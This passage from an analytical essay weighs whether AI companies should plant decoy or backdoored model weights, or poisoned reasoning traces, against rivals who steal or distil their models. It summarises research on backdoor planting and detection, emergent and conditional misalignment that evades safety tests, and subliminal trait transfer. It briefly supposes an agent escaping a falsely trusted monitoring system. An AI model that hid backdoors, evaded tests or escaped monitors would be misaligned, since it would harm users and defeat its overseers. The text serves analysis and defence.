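If the newest model is already on sale, the rival can ask the public version and the stolen one the same thousand questions, and will soon notice if the stolen copy is worse. If the newest model is unreleased, the rival can't compare them directly, but can still ask the stolen model about recent events. A model that knows nothing of the past eighteen months is probably not new. If the stolen model is an old one that the company once sold, the rival could also recognise it with the tests that developers use to prove theft.

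The old model has no flaw for further training to undo, and such training can only make it more useful. The rival gets all of the model's capabilities. It can also read the model's full reasoning, which companies often hide from customers, and nobody can cut off the rival's access.

The value of passing off an older model as the company's newest depends on how far behind the rival is. According to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns*, Chinese models have lagged behind the American frontier by about seven months on average since 2023. A rival seven months behind would gain little from a year-old model, and would wonder why the company's newest work was worse than its own. A three-month-old model would be more believable, but would move the rival forward by four months.

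A weak decoy might make the rival complacent, as the company would hope, but it could equally convince the rival that catching up was possible and worth a larger effort. The deception would also end when the company released its real model.

### A model that fails at certain tasks

The company could instead leave a version of its newest model that performs badly in one area, such as writing software for AI chips. The rival will notice if it tests that area and knows roughly what score to expect. Suppose the real model answers 80 per cent of a set of questions correctly and the altered one 70 per cent. In a test of 500 questions, chance alone rarely moves a score by more than about four points, so the ten-point drop would be clear. Detecting a two-point drop would take about 1,600 questions, but a drop that small would also do the rival much less harm.

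Without a published score for comparison, the rival might take the weakness for an ordinary limitation, since models are better at some subjects than others. It would then probably try to correct the weakness with further training. The closest evidence on whether this works comes from Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*. They trained small models on deliberately spoiled answers, then used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training favours the successful attempts. Unless the spoiling was severe, the models caught up with one trained on clean answers.

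Those flaws came from training data, and a flaw written into the weights of a large model might be harder to remove. But if the result carries over, a rival could repair the decoy during its normal work without learning that anyone had tampered with it. The rival could also use everything outside the weakened area from the first day. If the company mainly wants to keep one dangerous ability from the rival, it would be safer to leave no model at all.

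### A model with a backdoor

A backdoored model can pass every benchmark, because its flaw appears only when the trigger is present. *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026) notes that tests on ordinary inputs do not find backdoors, and that backdoors can persist through safety training. A backdoor is therefore harder to find by testing than a general weakness, and may be harder to remove. But it also leaves the intruder with the most capable model, since the model is otherwise as good as the company's best.

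The trigger also has to reach the model. The company can't send a secret phrase to a model that the rival uses only inside its own laboratory, so the trigger would have to occur naturally in the rival's work, and it might then turn up in the rival's tests too. A rare trigger could still get through testing and take effect later. If one ordinary input in 100,000 contains the trigger, 10,000 test questions have about a 10 per cent chance of including it, while ten million questions in later use would include it about 100 times. But 100 bad answers in ten million would hardly set back a laboratory unless each did serious damage, and such damage could also reach the people who use the rival's products.

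### The price of passing the rival's tests

A false training recipe can look right on paper and still be worthless, but weights that pass a capable rival's benchmarks are valuable. A model can't do well on a rival's own programming problems, which it hasn't seen before, unless it can program.

Let *V* be the value of the decoy to the rival, *H* the harm if its flaw takes effect, and *p* the chance that the flaw survives the rival's tests and further training. The decoy does more harm than good only if

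*pH* > *V*.

Suppose *V* is $80 million, about the figure RAND cited for the cost of training GPT-4. The flaw must cost the rival more than $320 million if it has a one-in-four chance of surviving, and more than $1.6 billion if the chance is one in twenty.

The company can reduce *V* by leaving a weaker model, but the rival will then rely on it less, which also reduces *H*. A cautious rival can also keep most of the value while avoiding most of the harm, for instance by using the stolen model to grade its own models' answers but not for anything where a rare failure would do serious damage.

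A decoy is easier to justify if it stops the intruder from searching for the real weights. Suppose the real model would be worth $200 million to the rival, and an old model used as the decoy would be worth $30 million. If the decoy lowers the chance that the intruder finds the real model from 30 to 10 per cent, it reduces the expected loss by $40 million and gives away $30 million. The company is $10 million better off, even if the decoy has no hidden flaw. But if the real weights were already safe, the company would have given away $30 million without reducing its risk.

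### Can a thief find the backdoor?

In most research on backdoors, an attacker plants the backdoor and a defender looks for it. Decoy weights reverse these roles, so better detection methods help the thief find the company's backdoor.

#### Backdoors that nobody can detect efficiently

The best-known theoretical result is in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), by the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues. It concerns classifiers, models that sort inputs into categories, and has two main parts.

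The first method works on any such model, but it hides the backdoor only from people who can question the model without seeing inside it. It uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. An input with a valid signature activates the backdoor, so finding such an input by questioning the model would be as hard as forging a signature.

The second part covers people who can see the weights and even the training data. Here Goldwasser and colleagues showed how to hide a backdoor only in certain simple models that learn from randomly chosen features of the data. Whoever plants the backdoor tampers with the random choices. Both parts assume, as is standard in cryptography, that certain problems are too hard for any practical computer to solve.

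A thief with stolen weights can see inside the model, so the first guarantee doesn't apply, and the second doesn't cover modern language models. The paper shows that no detector can be expected to find every backdoor in every model, but it doesn't give the company a ready way to hide one in a stolen language model. A thief who fails to detect a backdoor might also remove it by accident through further training.

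#### Backdoors planted through training examples

Most work on backdoors in language models uses a simpler method, adding training examples that pair the trigger with the unwanted behaviour. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that the trigger rule of a backdoor planted only this way can't be kept secret from someone who has the weights and enough examples.

The proof is that training the backdoor into the model is itself a way of learning the rule from examples. A rule too complicated to learn therefore can't be planted, and anyone with as many labelled examples can learn a planted rule by repeating the training. If the planted backdoor misses a share *ε*₁ of triggers and goes off by mistake on a share *ε*₀ of other inputs, the reconstructed rule will be wrong on at most the larger of the two shares.

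Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Planting and reconstruction both succeeded when the trigger depended on a simple secret, but both failed when recovering the secret would require solving a hard cryptographic problem.

This is of limited help to a thief, because the thief has no examples of the trigger. Kaneko says that having the weights does not by itself provide them. The company also controls all of the model's training, so it could write a backdoor directly into the weights or hide it in the random choices made during training. The proof does not cover these two methods, which earlier cryptographic backdoors used.

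#### Detectors in practice

Recent detectors have had mixed results, mostly on small models. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a method that examines the weights, without running the model, to identify a word or part of a word from the trigger. It succeeded with all 14 ordinary backdoors in two models of under 400 million parameters. But when training included a penalty meant to hide the trigger, the trigger no longer ranked first overall. In all eight models trained this way, it still ranked first in at least one of the places Khilar examined, so a more careful reading might have found it.

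Another detector, TRACE, compares a change in a model's weights with known harmful and harmless changes. *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* reports that TRACE scored 0.72 at detecting backdoors, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. TRACE needed examples of other backdoored changes to reach that score. A thief who has only the final weights would first need an earlier version of the model to work out what had changed.

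A third approach, published in 2026 as *Trigger in the Haystack*, lets the suspect model write freely in the hope that it will repeat something from its backdoor training. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tried this on a model with a backdoor related to Harry Potter, and only one of 512 samples involved the backdoor.

A rival therefore can't reliably test whether stolen weights are clean, which matters for Weiss's argument that a deception can succeed even after it is exposed. But a rival that understands this research has reason to distrust any stolen model, including a real one, so the company gets some of the benefit of a deception without planting anything.

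### Rivals that copy through the front door

Developers have more experience with rivals that query a public model without entering the network. In February 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic disclosed distillation campaigns against their models. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a congressional committee that employees of the Chinese company DeepSeek had found ways around its access restrictions to collect outputs. Google described an attack involving 100,000 queries to its Gemini model, according to Lawfare.

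The most detailed account was Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). It attributed over 16 million exchanges with Claude models to three Chinese companies, which had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. A second Anthropic report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), described larger campaigns that September.

| Company | Exchanges disclosed in February | Exchanges disclosed in September |
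|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million from May to July |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No total given |
| Alibaba | Not named | Over 151 million from May to July |
| Zhipu | Not named | Over 3.4 million in 17 days |
| Xiaomi | Not named | Over 400,000 in 20 days |

These figures come from Anthropic's own records, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses. Accusations against DeepSeek go back to early 2025 and drew a rebuttal at the time, as Javaheri and colleagues note. But American officials have since made similar charges. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said such campaigns let foreign developers release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of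 the cost. The joint warning from American agencies that September named six companies, including every company in the table except Xiaomi, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*. Just Security cautions that outsiders can't easily measure how much any campaign improved the rival's model.

### HoneypotNet

A company can spoil a copy of its model by planting a backdoor through the answers the copy learns from. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025) did this with image-recognition models in *HoneypotNet*. They replaced the last layer of the company's model with one that still gave accurate answers but created a backdoor in any model trained on them. Adding a particular small pattern to an image would then make the copy put the image in a category the company had chosen.

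To prepare this layer, the researchers repeatedly trained a small stand-in for the thief's copy, looked for a pattern that fooled it, and adjusted the answers to strengthen the effect. They then used five copying methods to collect 30,000 answers each from models trained on four sets of images. The pattern fooled the copies on 57 to 92 per cent of images. When the thief used a different model design, the lowest rate was 52 per cent. One standard detection method failed to distinguish images with the pattern from clean ones, and an attempt to remove the weakness had little effect.

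The copies worked well on images without the pattern. In one test, a copy of the protected model classified 82.3 per cent of such images correctly, compared with 83.0 per cent for a copy of the unprotected one. Wang and colleagues suggest that the owner could use the pattern to prove theft, or to disrupt the copy and force the thief to abandon it. To disrupt the copy, the owner would have to get altered images into the thief's system.

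Wang and colleagues report that honest users still got accurate answers. However, the method puts a weakness in the final layer of the company's own model so that the copy will share it. With larger patterns, they found that the public model also became much easier to fool. Someone who discovered the pattern might then use it against the company's customers.

HoneypotNet also gives a reason to doubt that backdoored decoy weights would work. The paper notes that a model trained to copy another tends to learn its main functions but not unrelated backdoors, which is why HoneypotNet's backdoor had to be tied so closely to the model's normal work. A rival that distrusted stolen weights could train its own model on the stolen model's answers to ordinary questions, and might get most of the ability without the backdoor. This is less clear for large language models, since the experiments used only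 image classifiers.

### Antidistillation sampling

For language models, the most valuable material is often the reasoning trace, the working a model writes out before its answer. *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) proposed altering the choice of words in these traces so that they still lead to the right answer but are bad for training another model.

A language model writes by giving every possible next word a probability and choosing among them. Call the company's model the teacher and the rival's the student. The method gives each word *x* a score of

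log *p*(*x*)/*τ* + *λ*Δ(*x*),

and chooses words with probabilities proportional to the exponential of their scores. Here *p*(*x*) is the teacher's normal probability for the word, and *τ* controls how random the choice is. Δ(*x*) estimates how much training on that word would harm a student, and *λ* sets how much weight to give this harm. The company doesn't have the rival's model, so it estimates Δ with a small stand-in, which it has to run twice for each word.

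Suppose two words have normal probabilities of 60 and 40 per cent, *τ* is 1, and only the second would harm a student, with Δ = 1. With *λ* = 0.5, the second word's probability rises from 40 to about 52 per cent. A word that normally had almost no chance would still be rare, so when *λ* is low the method mostly chooses among words that already made sense.

Savani and colleagues tested this on maths problems, with a student from a different family of models than the stand-in. The teacher could still answer 70 per cent correctly while producing traces that made the student worse than it was before training on them. Making the teacher's words more random could also spoil the traces, but the teacher's accuracy had to fall to 20 per cent before the student did that badly.

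#### What honest users lose

Later researchers found that accuracy alone understates the damage to the traces. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) reports that antidistillation sampling often produced traces that were ungrammatical, contained meaningless words or repeated in loops. Traces from a competing method, DOGe, changed subject abruptly. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) describes traces that switched to another language after a question in English, and notes that a model can reach the right answer while its reasoning becomes much less readable. This will bother customers who read the reasoning to check it, though it may not bother those who only want the answer. The distiller can also notice the nonsense and discard it.

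Both papers propose subtler methods. *Hiding in Plain Sight* altered only the sentences that most influence the rest of the reasoning, and found that students trained on the altered traces still did worse than those trained on clean ones.

Javaheri and colleagues raise a more basic problem with earlier tests, which stopped as soon as the student had finished copying. A real rival would probably go on to train the student with reinforcement learning, as many developers do with their own models. The researchers spoiled a teacher's traces at three strengths, which reduced the teacher's own performance by 10, 30 and 86 per cent. A teacher that normally solved 80 problems in 100 would then solve 72, 56 or about 11.

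Immediately after copying, the students trained on spoiled traces did worse than one trained on clean traces. After reinforcement learning, students from the two milder settings had almost caught up. They also did better than a model trained with reinforcement learning alone, so the spoiled traces had still helped them. Only the strongest setting did lasting harm, mainly because the teacher had become so bad. Javaheri and colleagues think even a 10 per cent loss would be too much for a company to impose on its customers.

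The student model had only half a billion parameters and was tested only on maths, so a larger model might respond differently. But the result suggests a weakness in both decoy weights and false answers. A rival can check many maths and programming answers automatically and use those checks in reinforcement learning to correct errors the model learned from the stolen material.

### Fake tools in Claude Code

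At least one developer has built a way to feed distillers false material. On 31 March 2026 a security researcher found that Anthropic had accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its programming assistant. *Claude Code's Source Code Leaked. Here's What We Found Inside* (2026) quotes Anthropic as calling this "human error in release packaging, not a security breach". According to the security company Trend Micro, the code included a feature that added fake tool definitions to stop competitors from training on Claude Code's traffic.

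A tool definition describes something a model can use, such as a program that searches files. If a rival recorded exchanges containing fake definitions and trained its own model on them, that model might learn about tools that don't exist. Anthropic revealed this feature by mistake in a leak of 512,000 lines of its own code, which shows how easily such a deception can come out. The feature's presence in the code doesn't show how widely Anthropic used it or whether it harmed anyone's model.

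In February 2026, Anthropic said it was developing safeguards to make its outputs less useful for distillation without making them worse for legitimate customers. The defences it listed that September included detecting and banning accounts, checking identities and summarising Claude's reasoning, but it did not mention giving false outputs.

A summary of a model's reasoning withholds information without adding anything false. Anthropic tested its summaries by training models on real transcripts, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The summaries clearly reduced the benefit of this training for programming and hacking tasks, but results for biology were mixed, and Anthropic called the defences "not yet highly robust" against deliberate attempts to get around them. Javaheri and colleagues found that, after reinforcement learning, a small student model gained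 about as much from summaries as from full reasoning.

Refusing to answer may work better than deception in a narrow area. Anthropic reports that Zhipu tried to copy the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Fable model, gave up because of the model's safeguards, and turned to an older Claude model and another American company's model. The refusals protected Fable without deceiving anybody, but they didn't stop Zhipu from trying other models.

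### How distillers differ from intruders

A company has more reason to spoil a distiller's material than an intruder's, because it can't keep a distiller out for long. Just Security reports that new accounts replaced banned ones within hours. However, Anthropic expects better defences against distillation to make stealing the weights comparatively more attractive, according to ai.rud.is.

The company also gets better feedback than it would from an intruder that copies the weights and runs them on its own hardware, where the company can't see how they are used. Here the company sees every question sent to its model, and if the rival releases a product, the company can test that product for the effects. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within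 24 hours.

People at the rival laboratory can't read millions of exchanges, so a false answer may get less scrutiny than a stolen memo or a set of weights. Software can still catch many of the errors, and Zhipu used Claude to score and filter its training data.

The greatest difference from planting a decoy file on a research server, which has no legitimate readers, is that honest customers use the same service as distillers. A company that gives false answers to suspected distillers will sometimes give them to honest customers by mistake. Anthropic found one network running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixing distillation with unrelated requests. If a company handled 100 million honest requests a day and wrongly suspected one in 1,000, it would give honest customers 100,000 false answers a day. A customer blocked by mistake knows it and can complain, but one who receives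 a false answer may act on it.

Even requests that do come from a distiller may have been written by honest people. Anthropic reports that Moonshot passed almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over ten days and showed those customers Claude's replies as if they came from its Kimi model. If Anthropic had given false answers, it would have misled people who did not know they were using Claude.

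## Harm that does not stay with the rival

A deception could harm outsiders other than Moonshot's customers, although the case for deception assumes that the harm stays with the rival. Doctored weights could spread harm further than false answers, because a rival can build them into products, publish them or use them to train other models. Experiments have tested how a flaw spreads within a model and from one model to another. Many companies outside China already build on Chinese models. The effects on a race or an agreement are mostly inference, because no laboratory is publicly known to have stolen doctored weights.

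### A narrow flaw can spread

Suppose the company alters its decoy model to write software with subtle faults, hoping to slow the rival's engineers. If the rival also sells the model and a hospital's programmers use it, the hospital gets faulty software too, even though the model is working as the company designed it.

Training a model to do one harmful thing can also make it behave badly on unrelated tasks, which Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) call emergent misalignment. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, training the finished model further on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that had a security hole and no warning about it. The resulting model wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time. It also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. For example, it suggested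 a hitman to someone who was tired of their husband. On eight selected questions, 20 per cent of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original model. The rate was about 50 per cent for the newer GPT-4.1.

Models trained on secure code did not behave this way, and neither did models trained on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example to teach a class. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the intent implied by the training examples matters as well as their content. If so, the hospital example is risky, because the company would be training its decoy to secretly harm the person asking for help. An old model with a false label needs no such training, so it should not carry this risk.

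#### How often it happens

Later work suggests the effect is real but far from universal. Schreiber and Goldstein (*Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, 2026) repeated the experiment on 12 open models, training each twice. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B became misaligned both times, and both have more than 200 billion parameters. A decoy of a company's newest model would probably be large too, although size explained less than half of the variation between models. Schreiber and Goldstein also point out that the original eight questions were selected because they produced interesting answers. In the original experiment, the rate on 48 questions chosen in advance was 6 per cent.

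*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) is more sceptical. Its experiments also produced misalignment, but much of the apparent, almost immediate recovery after a few good examples came from a difference in the length of the training answers. When the lengths matched, the models could become misaligned and recover repeatedly.

A decoy model trained to write insecure code would do so for whoever uses it, even if the company that made it avoided emergent misalignment. The company would have good reason to try, since a model that recommends murder would soon make the rival suspicious. Stopping training early might work. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models usually learned to write insecure code before they became broadly misaligned. In five of the seven training runs that produced misalignment, stopping early would have prevented it while keeping at least 90 per cent of the narrow skill. Betley and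 colleagues, who had followed a different model through training, doubted that stopping early would work.

#### Misbehaviour that tests miss

The company could also test the decoy for broad misbehaviour before leaving it on the server, and the rival could test it before selling it. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, give a reason to doubt both tests. They trained models on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversation, then asked the usual test questions with and without an instruction to format the answer as code.

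| Model | Misaligned answers to ordinary questions, with up to 90% insecure code in training | With the code format, 20% insecure code | With the code format, 90% insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Below 0.4% | 22.3% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | Below 2.1% | 31.2% | 43.3% |

The models seemed almost harmless until a question resembled the bad part of their training. Even training data with only 5 per cent insecure code produced some misalignment in the code format. In another experiment, a fifth of the training examples were recipes for poisonous fish dishes. The model gave no misaligned answers to a message about being bored on a road trip, but 8.7 per cent of its answers were misaligned when the message mentioned a fishing trip instead.

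Dubiński and colleagues also tried to repair models that had already learned from insecure code. After further training on 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation, a model could pass the standard tests and still misbehave when a question was formatted like code. A rival would probably train a stolen model further before selling it, and that training could hide the flaw from the rival's safety testers without removing the danger to customers. This is an inference from similar training, since none of these experiments used stolen weights.

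A broader set of tests would catch more. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (*Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, 2026) built one with 3,202 items covering eight kinds of bad behaviour, from deception to dangerous advice. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment could differ greatly in what they did wrong. A company that knew only its decoy's overall rate would therefore have little idea whom the decoy might hurt.

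### Passing a flaw to other models

A rival may use a stolen model to write training data for another model. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) found in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* that removing every faulty answer from such data before training does not always protect the new model.

Researchers instructed a model, the teacher, to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They kept only the plain numbers and trained a second copy of the original model, the student, on them. The share of answers in which the student named the owl as its favourite animal rose from 12 per cent to more than 60 per cent. They call this effect subliminal learning.

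They then used a GPT-4.1 teacher that had become misaligned through training on insecure code. They removed 34 numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666, but the student still gave misaligned answers about 10 per cent of the time. In a more realistic version, the teacher wrote out its reasoning on school maths problems, and the researchers kept only correct answers with no sign of misalignment. About 8 per cent of that student's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with less than 1 per cent for students of normal teachers.

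Cloud and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation for the case where both models start with the same weights. Let Δ_T be the change that a small training step makes to the teacher's weights, and Δ_S the change when the student takes one small step towards imitating the teacher's outputs, on any data at all. Then

Δ_T · Δ_S ≥ 0,

which means that the student never moves in the opposite direction to the teacher, and almost always moves partly in the same one. Numbers written by an owl-loving teacher can therefore shift the student towards owls.

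Their experiments found almost no transfer between models that started with different weights. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between OLMo and Qwen models in either direction. But Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found weak transfer in many more runs than chance would explain. They measured how often a student preferred the chosen animal more strongly than every comparison student did.

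| Teacher and student | Students above every comparison student | Median rise among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same small Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights and order of data | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different designs (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

Large rises between unrelated models were rare but did occur, including one of 61 points. The models in these experiments were tiny by current standards, and the trait was a favourite animal. Researchers also disagree about the cause. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small add-on to the model, but Tang and colleagues also observed it when they trained all of a model's weights.

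If these results carry over to decoys, the danger depends on how the rival uses the stolen model. If the rival trains an independent model on the decoy's answers, that model would probably pick up little that the rival could not see in the text. But fine-tuning copies of the decoy on its own answers could preserve the flaw, even if the rival filters those answers first.

The company's own models may be at greater risk than the rival's because they are more closely related to the decoy, which is an altered version of a model the company made. If the rival publishes text that the decoy wrote and the company collects it for fine-tuning, a company model with the same starting weights as the decoy could learn the flaw even after careful filtering. This risk is speculative, and the company could avoid it by building the decoy from a model it no longer uses.

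A technical remedy may soon be available as well. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) describes a method that detected and prevented subliminal transfer without making the student worse at its task. The method would help protect the public, but a rival could also use it to clean the data it gets from a decoy.

### Models that come back

A flaw could return to the company through subliminal learning, but only after an unlucky chain of events. It could return much more easily through published weights, because most Chinese AI models are open for anyone to download and build on. In *Cheaper, open and intelligent*, Chan and O'Brien (2026) reported in July that the five most popular models on the platform OpenRouter over the previous month were all Chinese. The American cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase was one of the companies switching to Chinese models to save money. Moonshot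 had just released Kimi K3, which Fortune (2026) described as the largest open-weight language model available, with 2.7 trillion parameters.

American developers also build their own products on these models. Harvey, a legal software company, made its Tenet model by training Kimi K3 further, according to its *Tenet Research Preview*. The Next Web's *Harvey’s first in-house model for legal work is here* reports that OpenAI has backed Harvey, and that confidential work for lawyers' clients now runs on Chinese weights.

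Users may not know where such a model came from. The programming company Cursor launched its Composer 2 model in March 2026 without mentioning that it was built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Cursor confirmed this after users noticed references to Kimi, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). In a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), Moonshot said it was proud to provide the foundation and that Cursor had access through an authorised commercial partnership.

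Chow (2026) reported in *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* that in July 2026 the White House adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on a large scale. The administration claimed that Moonshot had used Fable's outputs to build K3. Beijing rejects accusations of this kind as groundless. If this accusation is true, material from an American model went to Moonshot in Beijing and came back to American lawyers inside Tenet. There is no sign that any of the material was false, but a planted flaw could have reached them the same way.

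A developer that builds on a flawed model may weaken the flaw without knowing it is there. Cursor said that only about a quarter of the computing power behind Composer 2 went into the base model, and the rest into its own training. But the experiments on conditional misalignment suggest that extra training can also hide bad behaviour instead of removing it. A rival working for a government might never publish the stolen model, which would protect outsiders but leave the company unable to see what its decoy had done. False training recipes are less worrying here, because a model trained with one would probably be weaker than its competitors, and few people would want to build on it.

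The company could look for models descended from its decoy with the tests developers use to prove theft. If it found one in a hospital's software, it would have to choose between warning the hospital and keeping the operation secret. Warning the hospital would not remove the copies that other people had already downloaded.

The earlier condition for decoy weights, *pH* > *V*, weighed the likely harm to the rival against the model's value to it, and left out these losses. Let *E* be the harm to everyone else if the flaw takes effect. The condition becomes

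*p*(*H* − *E*) > *V*.

In the earlier example, the flaw had to cost the rival $320 million. If it also causes other people $200 million of harm, it has to cost the rival $520 million. If it harms others more than it harms the rival, making it harder to detect only makes matters worse.

### Whether a delayed rival slows down

A supporter of deception could accept all of this and still argue that delaying the rival is worth it. If the company is more careful than the rival, a few extra months could let it finish testing a dangerous model instead of rushing to stay ahead.

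A rival whose research is delayed may still release its model on schedule by cutting safety testing. Suppose it plans to finish training in January, spend six months on safety tests and release the model in July, but a false recipe delays the end of training until April. If the rival still tests for six months, it releases the model in October, and the company that planted the recipe gains three months. If the rival keeps to July, the company gains no time, and the public gets a model with half the intended testing.

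The rival's choice probably depends on how far behind it thinks it is, and false research can also change that estimate. A convincing memo about a breakthrough may persuade the rival's managers that they must hurry, a risk that Operation Shocker also carried. If the company pretended to be struggling instead, the rival might relax or, as with a weak decoy, try harder to catch up. There seems to be no public evidence on how AI laboratories respond to either signal, so these effects are inferred.

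There is better evidence that a company would have to slow more than one rival. Anastasios Angelopoulos, who runs the AI evaluation platform Arena, told Chan and O'Brien that Chinese laboratories were "putting a lot of pressure on one another". A false recipe that set back Moonshot would not slow DeepSeek or Alibaba, and Moonshot would then have domestic competitors to catch as well as American ones. Similarly, American export controls kept Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models offline for more than two weeks in June 2026, and the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 soon after the controls began. Angelopoulos said that restricting an American model could immediately create an opening for a Chinese competitor.

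Three extra months reduce the danger only if the company spends them on safety. If it spends them training a still more powerful model, the race continues with a larger gap, and the rival has more reason to cut corners on safety.

#### False safety research

Safety research is a particularly bad subject for deception. Suppose the company plants a false report that a monitoring system reliably stops AI agents from copying themselves to outside computers. The rival installs the system and gives its agents more freedom. If an agent escapes, it could attack the company's servers as easily as the rival's. A false report that a good safety method had failed could do similar damage by leading the rival to drop it.

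A company could exclude safety research from the deception, which would remove the most obvious danger. But the line between safety research and other research is not always clear. The emergent misalignment experiments began with what looked like a narrow question about insecure code, but their findings were about how a model behaves in general. A false recipe for training a model to write software could likewise change how safe the model is.

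Even with that exclusion, the rival might stop believing the company's true safety findings once it discovered any planted research. If the company later learned that a common training method makes very large models deceptive and tried to warn everyone, the rival might think the warning was another attempt to steer it away from something useful.

Published evidence can overcome some of this suspicion. Schreiber and Goldstein did not have to trust Betley and colleagues, because they could train open models themselves. They found that the effect was less common than the first results suggested. Warnings about a model that only the company has, or that costs $100 million to reproduce, would be much harder to check, and they may also be the ones that matter most.

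### Retaliation and agreements

The rival's government might treat a doctored model as an attack, particularly if it had hurt people. Discovery of the operation would add to the existing dispute between China and the United States over theft. Chan and O'Brien report that the American Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, has warned of further sanctions to protect intellectual property. The Chinese government, which has called the accusations of theft groundless, could make an accusation of its own and use it to justify measures against American companies that had nothing to do with the deception.

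A Chinese laboratory could also retaliate in kind by putting a backdoor in the next model it publishes. It would not need anyone to steal the model, because American companies download Chinese weights voluntarily. Chinese laboratories have a strong commercial reason not to do this, since they could lose their foreign customers if even one backdoor were discovered. That reason might not stop them if their government ordered it, or if they believed that American companies had done it first. No such retaliation is publicly known, and a government might choose to plant backdoors without any provocation.

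The argument that fear of sabotage could restrain a race might work for an open threat, but it gives little support to secret deception. If each government expects the other to wreck any reckless attempt to build a far more powerful AI, neither may think the attempt worth making. But false research cannot deter a rival that has not discovered it, and once the rival does, it may learn only to test stolen recipes more carefully. To deter it, the company's government would have to say what it would sabotage and under what conditions, and that warning would make the false material harder to plant.

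A deception could also make agreements harder to check. Suppose both governments agree not to let their laboratories train models above a certain size without safety tests, and to show each other the training logs. Suppose also that an honest laboratory can produce clean logs 95 per cent of the time, and a cheat can forge them only 10 per cent of the time. An inspector who starts out thinking that honesty and cheating are equally likely should, after seeing clean logs, be about 90 per cent confident that the laboratory is honest. If cheats can forge the logs 80 per cent of the time, that confidence should be only about 54 per cent.

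An organisation that has spent months producing false experiment records for an intruder has practised the kind of forgery that inspectors under such an agreement would need to detect. The other side now knows that the organisation has this skill, though its government may insist that it has never deceived an inspector.

The governments could respond by relying less on documents. Inspectors could count chips, measure the electricity a data centre uses or repeat part of a training run. Rivals who make agreements usually expect some spying and lying, and a good agreement should survive both. A discovered deception would therefore probably make an agreement more intrusive and expensive, though not necessarily impossible. But intrusive inspections are the ones that laboratories with valuable secrets are most likely to refuse.

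A known deception would also give anyone caught breaking the rules an excuse, as Operation Merlin might have given Iran. If an inspector found a forbidden training recipe in a Chinese laboratory, the laboratory could say that an American company had planted the file for it to steal.

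## Who may run such an operation, and who else it deceives

A company that plants a false training recipe needs the authority to do so and a way to avoid deceiving people who are entitled to the truth. Under American law, a company is fairly free to decide what it keeps on its own servers but has very little freedom to act on anyone else's. The government can do more, though some of its actions require approvals that mean more people learn of the deception.

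### False files on the company's own servers

No general American law stops a company from writing false documents and keeping them on its own computers, or from running a machine that exists only for intruders to attack. The company has to be more careful about recording what happens on those computers, because federal wiretap law restricts intercepting messages. Exceptions let a network's owner protect its property and let investigators record an intruder's traffic with the owner's consent. A company that watches an intruder on its working network will also record its own employees, who may have privacy rights, especially in Europe.

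US policy favours this kind of deception. The White House's *President Trump’s Cyber Strategy for America* (March 2026) promises AI tools to "detect, divert, and deceive threat actors", in a passage about protecting AI data centres and models. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Analyzing "President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America"* (2026) notes that the strategy relies more on companies to find and disrupt attackers than its 2023 predecessor did, and proposes no new regulations or liabilities for them. But the strategy only states intentions, and doesn't permit companies to do anything the law forbids.

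### Files that act on someone else's computer

The main limit is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal hacking law. Under the Act, it is a crime to access a computer without authorisation and take information from it, or to intentionally damage a computer without authorisation by knowingly transmitting a program, code or information. Damage includes any impairment of a system or its data. The law protects many computers abroad and has no exception for a victim acting against a thief.

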